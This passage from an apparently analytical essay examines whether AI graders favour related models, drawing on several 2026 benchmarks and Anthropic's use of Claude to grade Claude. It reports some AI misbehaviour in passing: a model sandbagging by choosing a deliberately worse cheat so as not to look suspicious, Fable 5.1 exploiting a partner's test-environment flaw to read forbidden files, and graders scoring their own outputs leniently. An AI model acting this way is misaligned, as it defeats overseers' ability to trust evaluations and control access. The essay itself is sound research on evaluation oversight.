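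The paper also tests a remedy: the three graders vote, with less weight given to those that depend on the graded model or on each other. This raised accuracy to 88.2 percent, from 84.7 percent with a simple majority. However, weighting the graders by their accuracy alone gave 88.1 percent, so correcting for dependence added very little.

### What company names miss

In Li and colleagues' main experiment, the students came from base models made by Mistral and Alibaba, while the graders came from OpenAI, Google and Meta. A rule against graders from the same company as the model they grade would have allowed all of these gradings, including the ones with leakage scores above 20 percent. It would also allow GPT-5 to grade Claude 4.6, despite evidence that their errors are related.

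The same rule can exclude graders whose tie to the graded model makes little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o share a developer, but they and the matching pair of Gemini models together produced a leakage score of only 2.8 percent. The experiment measured whether graders favour models trained on a related model's output, not whether they favour the related model itself. It therefore does not show that GPT-3.5 Turbo would grade GPT-4o fairly, but it suggests that two models from one company can have fairly different preferences.

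An evaluator could base the rule on lineage instead, but would need to know each model's history. Li and colleagues note that most developers do not disclose their training data, and they found few publicly documented pairs of teacher and student. A model may also learn from several teachers, some of which were themselves trained on other models' output. Developers that copy a competitor's model without permission have a reason to hide it. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #193*, from November 2026, lists "massive fraudulent distillation" among current problems and names a model called Astra as the favourite new target. If that is right, any register that relies on developers' declarations will omit some of the closest ties between models.

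When training records are missing, evaluators can compare the models' behaviour instead. CAPA and the two dependence measures need only the models' answers to a common set of questions, so an outsider can apply them to a commercial model whose training is secret. They capture shared errors but reveal little about shared style. Li and colleagues' classifier did detect style, but they already knew which three models were the teachers and had plenty of text from each student. Similarity is also a matter of degree, so an evaluator who wants to exclude similar graders has to choose a cutoff, and none of these studies provides one.

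### Whether a relative understands its relative better

One argument for deliberately choosing a related grader is that it may understand the model it grades better than an unrelated grader would. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), an experiment published on the forum LessWrong in November, cites research in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data could. Other work found that models explain their own internal workings better than outside models do, even when the outside models are more capable. If related models have some of this insight, excluding them could remove the graders most likely to notice when something is wrong. This insight would be valuable for supervising systems more capable than the people or models that check them.

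Garg also warns that a monitor built on the same base model may share the other model's dispositions, values and blind spots. Lee, a commenter on LessWrong, makes a similar point about debates in which a stronger model argues before a weaker grader. A grader from the same family as the debater might follow the arguments better, but might also miss the same errors. Lee proposes testing this idea by comparing pairs from the same family with pairs from different ones.

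Garg tested part of the argument by having language models trained to have different characters grade the same stories. Graders with different characters gave the same story different scores. But they only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family, and being from the same family as a story's author did not help them recognise the author's character.

Related graders showed only slight favouritism and failed to recognise the author's character, so these findings give little reason either to ban them from this task or to seek them out. Because scores changed with the grader's character even on identical stories, an evaluator who checks only for shared lineage could miss a larger source of variation. Recognising an author's character in a story is also a narrow test of insight, and a related grader might still be better at finding a hidden flaw in a program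 or a deceptive step in an argument.

Goel and colleagues provide some evidence against using related models as graders. It comes from a similar problem, in which a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from them. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the stronger model improved by 7.4 percentage points on average, and it gained more on tasks where the two models made different mistakes. Controlling for the gap in accuracy weakened this link, but it remained significant (a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and gain). A supervisor that makes different mistakes from the model it trains could correct errors that a more similar supervisor would have confirmed.

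## Benchmarks that tested graders from the same company, and one that barred them

Anyone who tests models from all the leading AI companies has to decide whether those companies' models can also be graders. In four benchmarks published in 2026, researchers used such graders and reported evidence that helps show how much it mattered when a grader and a tested model came from the same company. In a fifth, researchers barred graders from every company whose models were being tested.

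### Changing one vote on a panel

In *AURA-Eval*, an AI agent takes over a task at a risky moment, such as choosing which household devices to switch off when the list includes the refrigerator and the security camera. Three graders, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, vote on whether its next action is safe. Four of the tested models share a developer with a grader, so the researchers replaced the related grader with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and counted the votes again. The largest change in the share of actions labelled safe was 2.0 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval for every model's change included zero.

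This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an interval around 2.0 that includes zero also reaches about 4.0 if it is roughly symmetric. The test therefore cannot rule out an effect of that size. Four points would not explain the main result, since the closest groups of frontier and ordinary open-weight models were 12.9 points apart. But when the agent had a safe way to do what the user asked, the frontier models' unsafe rates ranged only from 5.4 to 7.4 percent, so a shift of two points could reorder them.

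Majority voting also dilutes any bias, because replacing one grader can change the verdict only when the other two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20 percent of a model's actions, and on those the related grader is 10 points more likely than its replacement to vote "safe". The swap then lowers the model's safe rate by 2 points (0.20 × 0.10). This method, called vendor replacement, measures how much the grader's relationship to the model affected the published score, which is what readers of the benchmark need to know. The result shows little about how the same grader would behave alone.

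A difference in severity could also hide favouritism. If DeepSeek is more lenient than the grader it replaces, its leniency could offset the favouritism that the swap removes. The reported results cover only the four related models, so there are no unrelated ones for comparison. Three of the four (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) are also on the panel, so only the Claude Sonnet 4.6 result tests whether a grader favours another model from its company.

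When a panel agrees on nearly everything, one biased member can do little harm. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the limit on that harm. It tested AI systems that review scientific papers by planting 357 errors in 30 recent papers, such as percentages that add up to more than 100 or a citation that reverses the cited paper's conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash then decided whether each review had caught each error. The reviewers included other Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so the panel grading each of these included a model from the same developer.

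All three graders agreed on 93.5 percent of 4,084 verdicts. Changing one vote in a unanimous verdict still leaves a two-to-one majority, so a single biased grader could have decided at most the other 6.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had some extra influence because it alone re-examined about a third of the verdicts with access to the full paper. It reversed 2.7 percent of all verdicts. Favouritism by one grader could therefore have changed no more than about 9 percent of verdicts overall, although the share could be higher for a particular reviewer.

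That limit is small compared with the largest differences in the audit. On the astrophysics papers, with a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5 percent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9 percent. Claude finished well behind GPT-5.5 even though a Claude grader made the final decision on many verdicts. With longer instructions, however, GPT-5.5 caught 61.3 percent and the coding agent Claude Code caught 61.0 percent, a gap so small that a few biased votes could reverse the order.

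### Comparing the gaps that different graders report

When a benchmark uses a single grader, no other grader's scores can offset its bias. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to score how 24 models behave under pressure, from 1 to 5. In one scenario, a user asks for help polishing the financial projections of a business that loses $90 on every customer, and cites his start-up experience when the model objects. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first with 4.66 and Claude Opus 4.5 second with 4.65, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 4.53.

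To check whether Claude had favoured Claude models, Petrova and Burden had Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 transcripts. Claude rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than the others, compared with 0.39 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.35 for Gemini 3 Pro. If Claude had inflated the scores of Claude models, its gap should have been larger than the other graders' gaps, but it was the smallest of the three.

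Comparing gaps removes the effect of a grader's overall strictness, which lowers both groups' scores equally. Strictness did differ here, as Claude gave an average score of 4.06 and GPT-5.2 gave 3.43. Graders can also differ in how widely they spread their scores. To adjust for this, each gap can be divided by the standard deviation of that grader's scores, which gives 0.245 for Claude, 0.253 for GPT-5.2 and 0.219 for Gemini. Claude's figure exceeds the average of the other two by 0.009, which fits the remaining bias of 0.01 that Petrova and Burden reported.

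Favouritism by the other graders would have made Claude look more biased, so it would not have hidden a bias in Claude. If GPT-5.2 overrated OpenAI's models, its average score for non-Claude models would rise and its gap in Claude's favour would shrink, making Claude's own gap look larger by comparison.

This method, like the column comparison in the four-family tournament, cannot detect a preference that all the graders share. Petrova and Burden argue that outside graders would not reproduce a bias towards Claude's style, but that assumes the outside graders don't prefer the same style.

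Human scores could settle this, but the researchers did not report whether people saw the same gap between Claude and the other models. Five people rated each of 50 transcripts, and their average scores correlated strongly with Claude's, at 0.84, but that figure covers all the models together. People and Claude also rarely ticked the same faults when explaining a low score. Their agreement was 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they may have reached similar scores using different standards.

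The 0.01 has no reported margin of error either. Three of the 24 models were Claude models, so if the transcripts were spread evenly, only about 56 of the 450 came from Claude. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-5.2 was 0.13 points. The comparison makes a large bias unlikely, but may not be precise enough to show that the lead is real.

### A medical test with a different result

A similar comparison in medicine did find favouritism. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health questions, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe model should notice that something is missing, express uncertainty or ask a question, rather than answer confidently. Four models answered all 50 and then graded all 200 answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that each grader found appropriate,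 with self-grades in bold.

| Graded model | GPT-5.5 as grader | Claude Opus 4.8 as grader | Grok 4.3 as grader | Gemini 3.5 Flash as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | **86** | 78 | 67 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 | **94** | 90 | 92 |
| Grok 4.3 | 84 | 78 | **74** | 74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 72 | 56 | **72** |
| All four models | 84 | 81 | 72 | 76 |

GPT-5.5 passed 86 percent of its own answers, and the other graders passed 69.7 percent of them on average, a difference of 16.3 points. But GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient grader overall. Afrasyab's severity adjustment, a "difference-in-differences", subtracts the leniency that it showed towards the other models:

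1. On its own answers, GPT-5.5 was 86.0 − 69.7 = 16.3 points more lenient than the other graders.
2. On the other three models' answers, it was 83.3 − 78.0 = 5.3 points more lenient.
3. The difference is 16.3 − 5.3 = 11.0 points of apparent self-preference.

The adjustment can also reveal favouritism that isn't visible in the raw figures. Grok graded itself 5 points lower than the other graders did, but it was so strict with everyone else that its adjusted figure is +4. The adjustment also raises Gemini's figure from +5 to +11 and lowers Claude's from +2 to −2.

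These adjusted figures probably exaggerate self-preference, because three of the nine grades in the other graders' step 2 average are scores they gave themselves. If every grader favoured itself by g points, the other graders would look g/3 points more lenient than they are, and the adjusted figure would be 4g/3. The four adjusted figures average 6 points, which on this assumption corresponds to a self-preference of about 4.5 points.

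Afrasyab also fitted a statistical model to the individual verdicts, controlling for each graded model's quality and each grader's strictness. The estimated self-preference across all four was 0.35 in log-odds, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.56. An effect of that size would raise a 70 percent pass rate to about 77 percent. For GPT-5.5 alone, the interval included zero.

To check whether the overall result could be due to chance, he tried all 24 ways of matching the four graders with four "own" models. The real matching produced the strongest effect, which gives a p-value of 1 in 24, or about 0.04. This test cannot produce a lower value, so it could not have given very strong evidence. He had not planned the analysis and added it in response to review.

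Afrasyab calls the effect a "same-provider association", but the test included only one model from each company. The experiment therefore measures self-grading and cannot show whether GPT-5.5 would favour a different OpenAI model.

### Leaving out each model's own grader

Afrasyab had originally planned to use GPT-5.5 as the only grader. When he scored each model with only the three graders from other companies, the share of cases in which it was judged too confident was higher than under GPT-5.5 alone. The share rose from 6 to 8 percent for Claude, from 14 to 30 percent for GPT-5.5, from 16 to 21 percent for Grok and from 28 to 33 percent for Gemini.

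The paper's abstract describes this as changing which model seems to over-commit least, but Claude came first both times. Instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to third. It had held second place by only one answer, since 14 and 16 percent of 50 answers are seven and eight.

The new figures don't give a corrected ranking, because each model now has a different set of graders. GPT-5.5's panel loses GPT-5.5, the most lenient grader, while Grok's panel keeps it and loses Grok, the strictest. Across all four models, the graders left for GPT-5.5 pass 76.3 percent of answers on average, and those left for Grok pass 80.3 percent. Two equally good models graded by these panels would therefore score about four points apart, nearly half the nine-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Grok.

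An evaluator can compare two models on a common scale by using only graders with no tie to either. For GPT-5.5 and Grok, those are Claude and Gemini. Together they passed 71 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 76 percent of Grok's. Grok is still ahead, but by five points. This method works for pairs but is awkward for a whole leaderboard, because each pair may need different graders.

Keeping all four graders would also have put Grok ahead of GPT-5.5. The order stayed the same when Afrasyab removed any one grader from the full panel. GPT-5.5's self-preference changed the ranking only when GPT-5.5 was the sole grader, so a balanced panel would have preserved the order without excluding any grader.

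Neither remedy makes the graders as strict as a doctor. Two independent doctors rated 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. One found 52 percent appropriate and the other 70 percent, while GPT-5.5 passed 84 percent and Claude passed 80 percent. The stricter doctor rejected about a quarter of the answers that all four graders passed. Because the doctors disagreed, the right pass rate is uncertain, but compared with the stricter doctor, the graders' general leniency was a larger problem than self-preference.

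### Barring every company under test

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) measured how often each of 19 models refused to help with protein design, using 141 requests about targets that ranged from harmless human proteins to dangerous toxins. It barred graders from any company with a model in the test, which excluded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and five Chinese companies. The graders were NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B, Cohere's Command R+ and AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large, all from 2024 and older than most of the models they graded.

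These graders may have been less capable than the ones the rule excluded, but that seems to have made little difference to the refusal rate, the main measure. Their average agreement was 0.887 on Krippendorff's alpha, and all three chose different labels for only 257 responses, or 2 percent. In all but one of those cases, the final label was some form of refusal or non-response, so the disagreement hardly affected the rate.

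Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, so the panel was also compared with a much simpler method, a program that searches for typical refusal phrases. Their verdicts matched on 97.3 percent of 150 responses. In all four disagreements, the program missed a hedged refusal that the panel caught. If a phrase search does almost as well, the task doesn't need a very capable grader.

Weidener and colleagues also reported that nine models partly complied with at least 10 percent of the most sensitive requests while refusing fewer than half. Partial compliance is a finer label and harder to assign, because a grader has to notice what a technical answer leaves out. The comparison with the phrase search does not test that ability, and a stronger grader might have given different labels.

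Stronger graders might not have been usable, however. When Afrasyab tried to grade the original health conversations with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's safety filter blocked every request, and he had to use an older model. Requests about dangerous pathogens could easily trigger similar filters. If they did, Weidener and colleagues lost fewer usable graders than their list of barred companies suggests.

The rule also left the researchers with few replacement graders. When two of the original graders were unavailable for a follow-up on how instructions affect refusals, they brought in Writer's Palmyra X5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Palmyra applied the label "non-responsive" to 58.1 percent of the responses it graded, compared with 17.3 percent for Jamba and 10.5 percent for Llama. The researchers read the affected responses, found long technical answers, and stopped counting non-responsive answers as refusals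 in the follow-up. Palmyra had no tie to any tested model, but it caused a far larger error than any favouritism measured in the other benchmarks.

Exclusion also made it harder to add a model. When the researchers added NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, they could not use NVIDIA's grader for it, so Jamba and Llama 3.1 70B graded it instead. Llama's developer, Meta, also had a model in the test, so this panel met only a looser version of the rule, that no grader may share a company with the model it is grading. The researchers left Nemotron 3 Super out of their main statistical comparison of companies because a different panel had graded it.

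The original panel included NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which NVIDIA made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1, and this grader scored Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. That complies with the rule as written, because NVIDIA and Meta are separate companies, but it conflicts with the rule's purpose if the aim is to prevent favouritism that comes from shared training. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, inherited training data biased graders more than a shared brand did.

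The breach probably did not affect the results, because Llama 3.3 refused only 0.1 percent of requests and the other two graders could outvote Nemotron. It is also unclear which label a biased grader would choose, since whether a refusal is good depends on whether the request is dangerous. But Weidener and colleagues say their rule guarantees that no grader evaluates a model from "its own organisational lineage", and readers could take that phrase to cover training as well as ownership.

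### Why the results differ

The medical result conflicts with the others less than it appears to, because it describes individual graders, whereas *AURA-Eval* measured the effect on a panel's verdict. GPT-5.5 passed its own answers 16 points more often than the outside graders did. Averaging its grades with theirs raises its pass rate by only four points, from 69.7 to 73.8 percent, and part of that rise comes from its general leniency. *AURA-Eval* does not easily rule out an effect of about that size. The medical estimate is also imprecise, with 50 answers per model, so the true effects could be similar.

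The marking instructions may explain some of the difference. Graders in *AURA-Eval* received a description of the specific risk in each scenario, those in the peer-review audit received a record of the planted error, and Petrova and Burden's received a list of good and bad behaviours for each scenario. Afrasyab used one general criterion for every answer, and by his own count, 14 of the 33 shortened questions he checked for the doctors' sample were still answerable. All four of his graders agreed on 88 percent of the answers to truly incomplete questions, but on only 65 percent of the answers to questions that were still answerable. An unclear criterion leaves more room for a grader's preferences, although he did not test whether self-preference was stronger on the unclear questions.

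Specific instructions are not a complete protection. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even when graders marked answers against objective criteria.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which graded the medical answers, are newer than the Claude and GPT models on the *AURA-Eval* panel, so the favouritism did not come from outdated graders. The favouritism also varied by company. Claude Opus 4.5 showed none in the test by Petrova and Burden, replacing Claude Opus 4.6 made no detectable difference in *AURA-Eval*, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded itself slightly harshly in the medical test. The evidence on OpenAI's and Google's graders is mixed, with no detectable effect for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro but adjusted figures of 11 points for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Since the task changed along with the model version, an evaluator cannot tell from these results which made the difference.

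## Anthropic's use of Claude to grade Claude

Anthropic trains Claude, tests each new version before release, and has other Claude models grade many of the tests. It publishes the results in a system card, a safety report released with the model. Most of the researchers behind the experiments in earlier sections sold neither the grader nor the graded model, but Anthropic sells both. It also chooses the tests and interprets the scores, so either the grader or the company could introduce bias.

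### What Claude grades

The largest job is the automated behavioural audit, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes in detail. (The two names refer to one model with different safeguards.) The audit has three steps:

1. Anthropic supplies about 2,100 descriptions of scenarios, most of them handwritten. Some invite misuse, some give the model a chance to misbehave on its own initiative, and others are routine.
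2. An investigator model acts out each scenario with the model under test. It can play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try another approach.
3. A separate grader reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen qualities, such as deceiving the user or helping with fraud.

Each model goes through about 4,100 sessions. Two versions of Mythos 5, one without safeguards, investigated its successor, Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was also the grader. Anthropic's experts read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts from the whole assessment.

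Claude models also did other grading for the same card. Opus 4.8 searched training episodes for cheating and for signs that the model was thinking about how it would be graded. Mythos 5 reviewed a near-final draft of the alignment chapter, with access to many of the company's internal discussions. It called the draft "accurate and unusually candid" but listed some omissions, including two observations by outside partners that the chapter covered only in aggregate. Anthropic published the review and replied that it could not describe those observations without the partners' approval, so readers cannot judge how much the omission matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader assessment from August, also contains a review by Claude.

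Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) shows how people and AI graders divide the work. To check whether the model was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score 1,000 transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs of this and for anything else that seemed worrying. A researcher then read all twenty transcripts with a sandbagging score above 1 or a general concern score above 3, and judged that one showed genuine sandbagging-related behaviour. In that transcript, the model had found several ways to cheat on a task and chose one with a worse score because a perfect score would look suspicious.

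Human review of this kind corrects false alarms. In one of the twenty cases, Sonnet had flagged a submission as incomplete because it had seen only part of a long transcript. But if a grader is too lenient, the transcripts it wrongly clears never reach the researcher. To catch those errors, Anthropic would also have to have people review a random sample of the transcripts with low scores.

Leniency matters less when every model in a comparison is a Claude model. If a Claude grader takes half a point off every Claude model's misbehaviour score, the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 stays the same. Anthropic uses the audit mainly for such comparisons because it considers the absolute scores hard to interpret. The half point matters when Anthropic compares Claude with a competitor's model or uses the scores as evidence that a risk is low.

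A grader could also favour its own transcripts over those of other Claude models, which would distort even these comparisons. In the September audit, Mythos 5 gave its own transcripts worse scores for overall misaligned behaviour than it gave those of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. That makes a strong self-preference less likely but doesn't rule out a mild one, since Mythos 5's transcripts may have deserved even worse scores.

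Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots of the audit, including very long tasks and non-English conversations, but not the relationship between the grader and the graded model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on LessWrong, raises that relationship as one of its three main objections, because evaluators drawn mostly from one model family may agree due to shared assumptions. The critique concludes that Anthropic is more confident in some verdicts than its methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

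### The label test

Anthropic tests its graders for one kind of favouritism. The Mythos Preview card describes the concern that a Claude grader might score a transcript too leniently if it recognises the author as itself or as "another Claude model that shares its idiosyncrasies". Anthropic had a weaker model carry out a series of tasks, in some of which it did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Each grader scored the safety of the behaviour on a ten-point scale. The grader's instructions attributed the transcript either to Claude or to another leading model, and Anthropic measured how much the score rose when the instructions named Claude.

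The September card repeats the test for Mythos 5.1 with transcripts that all show unacceptable behaviour. The results from the two cards are:

| Grader | Extra leniency when told that Claude wrote the transcript |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when the instructions reminded the grader that it was Claude |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of four versions of the test |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
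| Earlier version of Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1 points, not statistically significant |
| Opus 4.7 | Present |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 points, statistically clear |

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) has no section on this test. However, the September card describes Mythos 5.1 as the first model since Opus 4.7 with a clear bias, which implies that any models Anthropic tested in between did not have one. The change may be smaller than that wording suggests, because a significant result of 0.1 and an insignificant result just below 0.1 could come from graders with nearly the same bias.

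The test isolates the label because the transcript stays the same. Write the grader's score as

score = q + f + ℓ

where q is what the transcript deserves, f is any bonus for a familiar style, and ℓ is the bonus for the Claude label, which is zero when the label names another model. Subtracting the two scores gives

(q + f + ℓ) − (q + f) = ℓ

The quality of the transcript cancels, so it cannot confound the result. But f also cancels, so a grader could add two points to every transcript that sounds like Claude and still get a perfect result.

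To keep graders from recognizing their own work, Anthropic had a Haiku-class model that was not one of the graders write the transcripts. But Haiku is Anthropic's line of small Claude models, so the transcripts probably had some of the Claude family's style under both labels. A grader that detected this style might have discounted the label attributing a transcript to another company's model, which would make the measured effect of the label too small.

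The label test does not address the original worry, which was that a grader would recognise a related model's output without a label. To measure f, Anthropic would need unlabelled transcripts from Claude and from other companies' models, along with scores from people or outside graders. Petrova and Burden's comparison comes close and found almost no bias in Claude Opus 4.5, but it covered only one Claude grader and one task.

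An average difference of 0.1 points is small, but it could come from larger errors in a few transcripts. One transcript in ten might gain a full point, or one in fifty might gain five. The second pattern would be worse for a safety test, because a five-point error could turn a clear failure into a pass. Publishing the spread of the differences as well as the average would show which pattern is closer to the truth.

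Anthropic also does not always rely on the graders it tests in the same card. Mythos 5.1 has the 0.1-point bias, but Mythos 5 graded the September audit. In April, Sonnet 4.6 graded the sandbagging transcripts even though the same card reports noticeable favouritism in most versions of its label test. Whether this favouritism affected the sandbagging result depends on whether the transcripts or instructions revealed that Claude was the author. If they did, Anthropic could easily have hidden the name, a precaution that the label experiment by Chae and colleagues also suggests.

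### Comparing Claude with competitors

Any general leniency towards Claude no longer cancels out when the comparison includes other companies' models. In November 2025, Anthropic published such a comparison of political even-handedness, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader. The test gave each model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. The grader read both answers and judged whether the model had put equal effort and care into them.

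Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 percent, GPT-5 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 66 percent. The grader therefore placed two competitors above both Claude models, although the gaps at the top are small enough that a bias of two or three points could have changed the order. Llama 4 scored 28 points below Sonnet 4.5. That gap is far larger than most estimates of favouritism in earlier sections, so a preference for Claude is unlikely to account for all of it.

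As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92 percent of the even-handedness verdicts, whereas human graders agreed with one another only 85 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the scores do not depend on one company's grader. But overall agreement could still be above 90 percent if the graders agreed on nearly every answer from five models and often differed on the sixth. The most useful figure for detecting bias is therefore the agreement rate on each model separately, particularly Claude and Llama.

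GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so it too had a tie to a model it was grading. Neither grader was related to Llama 4, but if both were biased against its style, their agreement would not reveal that. Human grades of Llama's answers could reveal it, as long as the people grading came from both political sides.

The paired design reduces the risk from stylistic preference. A grader that likes Claude's style will probably like it in both essays, which has little effect on whether they match. The design doesn't remove the more serious risk of shared political assumptions. If Claude learned in training that a slightly one-sided pair of answers is balanced, a Claude grader will probably consider the pair balanced too. The grading instructions also reflect Anthropic's own definition of even-handedness, which Anthropic trains Claude to meet.

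Anthropic still routinely tests its models for even-handedness, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slight improvement over Opus 5. A grader that favours all Claude models equally would not affect that comparison, but if the grader and both models share an assumption about what counts as balanced, the test could miss a fault in both.

### Petri

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool that lets others run tests like the behavioural audit. The user writes a short instruction, for example describing a situation in which a model might deceive someone. An auditor model turns the instruction into a simulated conversation with the model under test, and a grader scores the transcript. The user chooses which model fills each role.

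Anthropic's 2025 pilot covered 14 models and 111 instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best overall. A high score for a Claude model on a test that Anthropic designed invites suspicion, even if the grader is fair. Anthropic later used graders from three companies for its Petri comparisons.

Averaging scores from three companies' graders reduces the effect of each grader's bias, but it can leave other companies' models at a disadvantage. If each grader gives its own company's models three extra points, the average gives all three companies' models one extra point. The comparison among those three is fair, but a model from a fourth company, such as Llama or Grok, is unfairly one point behind. If the graders' biases differ in size, the comparison among the three will also be somewhat unfair.

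Using a panel of graders also doesn't correct for bias in the auditor, the model that chooses what to say next, how hard to push and when to give up. If the auditor learned in training which arguments work on Claude, it may expose more of Claude's weaknesses than of a competitor's. If it shares Claude's blind spots, it may never try the arguments that would work. Either way, the graders see only the conversations the auditor produced. An evaluator could check for this by repeating the audit with auditors from several companies while keeping the same graders.

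In 2026 Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, an organisation that develops software for AI evaluations. Anthropic therefore no longer controls changes to the tool, such as new default instructions or scoring rules. Previously it could have adjusted the tool to suit Claude, which a mixed panel would not have prevented. However, when Anthropic runs Petri for a system card, it still chooses the scenarios, the graders and the results to report. The test would be independent of the company only if an outsider made those choices.

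### The company's choices

Picking the most favourable grader can inflate a score considerably even if no grader is biased. Suppose five graders are all fair on average, but each one's score for a model has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of two points. A developer that tries all five and publishes the highest score will overstate the model's quality by about 2.3 points on average (2 × 1.16, the expected maximum of five standard normal draws). The same applies to trying five versions of the grading instructions. Nothing in the system cards suggests that Anthropic picks graders this way, but a reader who sees only the final setup could not tell.

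The instructions can also openly favour a company. One score in the behavioural audit measures whether a model has violated Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. This is a sensible way to check whether training worked, but it would give Claude an advantage in comparisons between companies, because only Anthropic trained its models to follow the document.

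Claude can affect its own evaluation in ways that tests of graders don't cover. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical reading of the Opus 4.6 card, notes that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. The critique praises Anthropic for disclosing this but objects that the company did not resolve the circularity. Even with a perfectly fair grader, the scores would be misleading if the model under test had introduced an error, on purpose or by accident, into the software that collects them.

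The broader objection is that a company testing its own grader designs the test, runs it and publishes the result. For example, Anthropic chose to measure the effect of a label, which was small, and did not report a matching test of familiar style, whose effect could be larger. It may have had good practical reasons, since a label is much easier to vary than a style, but an outsider who doubted Claude graders would probably have started with style.

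Anthropic's best reply is that others can repeat the work. It published the prompts and grading instructions for the even-handedness test, and anyone can download Petri and swap in a different grader. A company that skewed these tests could be exposed by a competitor or an academic with a modest budget. Selective reporting is also harder to sustain when others can run the combinations the company left out.

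This reply is weaker for the behavioural audit. Some of the audit's sessions include copies of Anthropic's internal code and records of its employees' real work, which the company cannot simply publish. The investigator without safeguards is not publicly available, and Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, the grader. Anthropic states that, except where marked, its alignment tests do not reuse tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training. This is an important precaution against training a model to pass the tests, but outsiders cannot confirm it without seeing the training material.

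When a public tool and a company's own tests disagree, the company still decides which to believe. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned the possibility of being in a test more often than recent models did in Anthropic's own tests, but less often in Petri, the public tool. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. It was trusting the less flattering result, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

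thezvi's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* disputed Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. Days earlier, METR, an independent testing organisation, had estimated that AI was accelerating Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, which thezvi considered close in ability, so it does not directly contradict Anthropic's conclusion.

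Anthropic's record supports the case for some outside testing. In the September card, Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its internal tests, caught several recent incidents. In one of them, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in a partner's test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident as minor, but no grader, from any model family, can score behaviour that the company's scenarios never produce. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside assessors in the company, which would give them a chance to choose some of those scenarios.

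### Swapping models with OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

In the exchange, each company tested the other's models. A company gains if its competitor looks unsafe, so favourable findings about a competitor are more credible. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini were as well aligned as its own models or better in its simulated tests, which neither commercial interest nor a preference for Claude would explain. It was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with misuse. Those criticisms need more checking because they serve Anthropic's interests.

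Each company still used tests it had developed on its own models. Such tests may target weaknesses the developer has already found and fixed in its own models, which would make a competitor's look worse even with a fair grader. They may also depend on technical details, such as how a model receives instructions or uses tools, that suit one company's models better. An exchange therefore addresses the incentive to flatter one's own model, but not the choice of grader, prompt or scenario. Petri with graders from several companies has roughly the opposite strengths, since it spreads the grading across companies but a developer can still run it on its own model.

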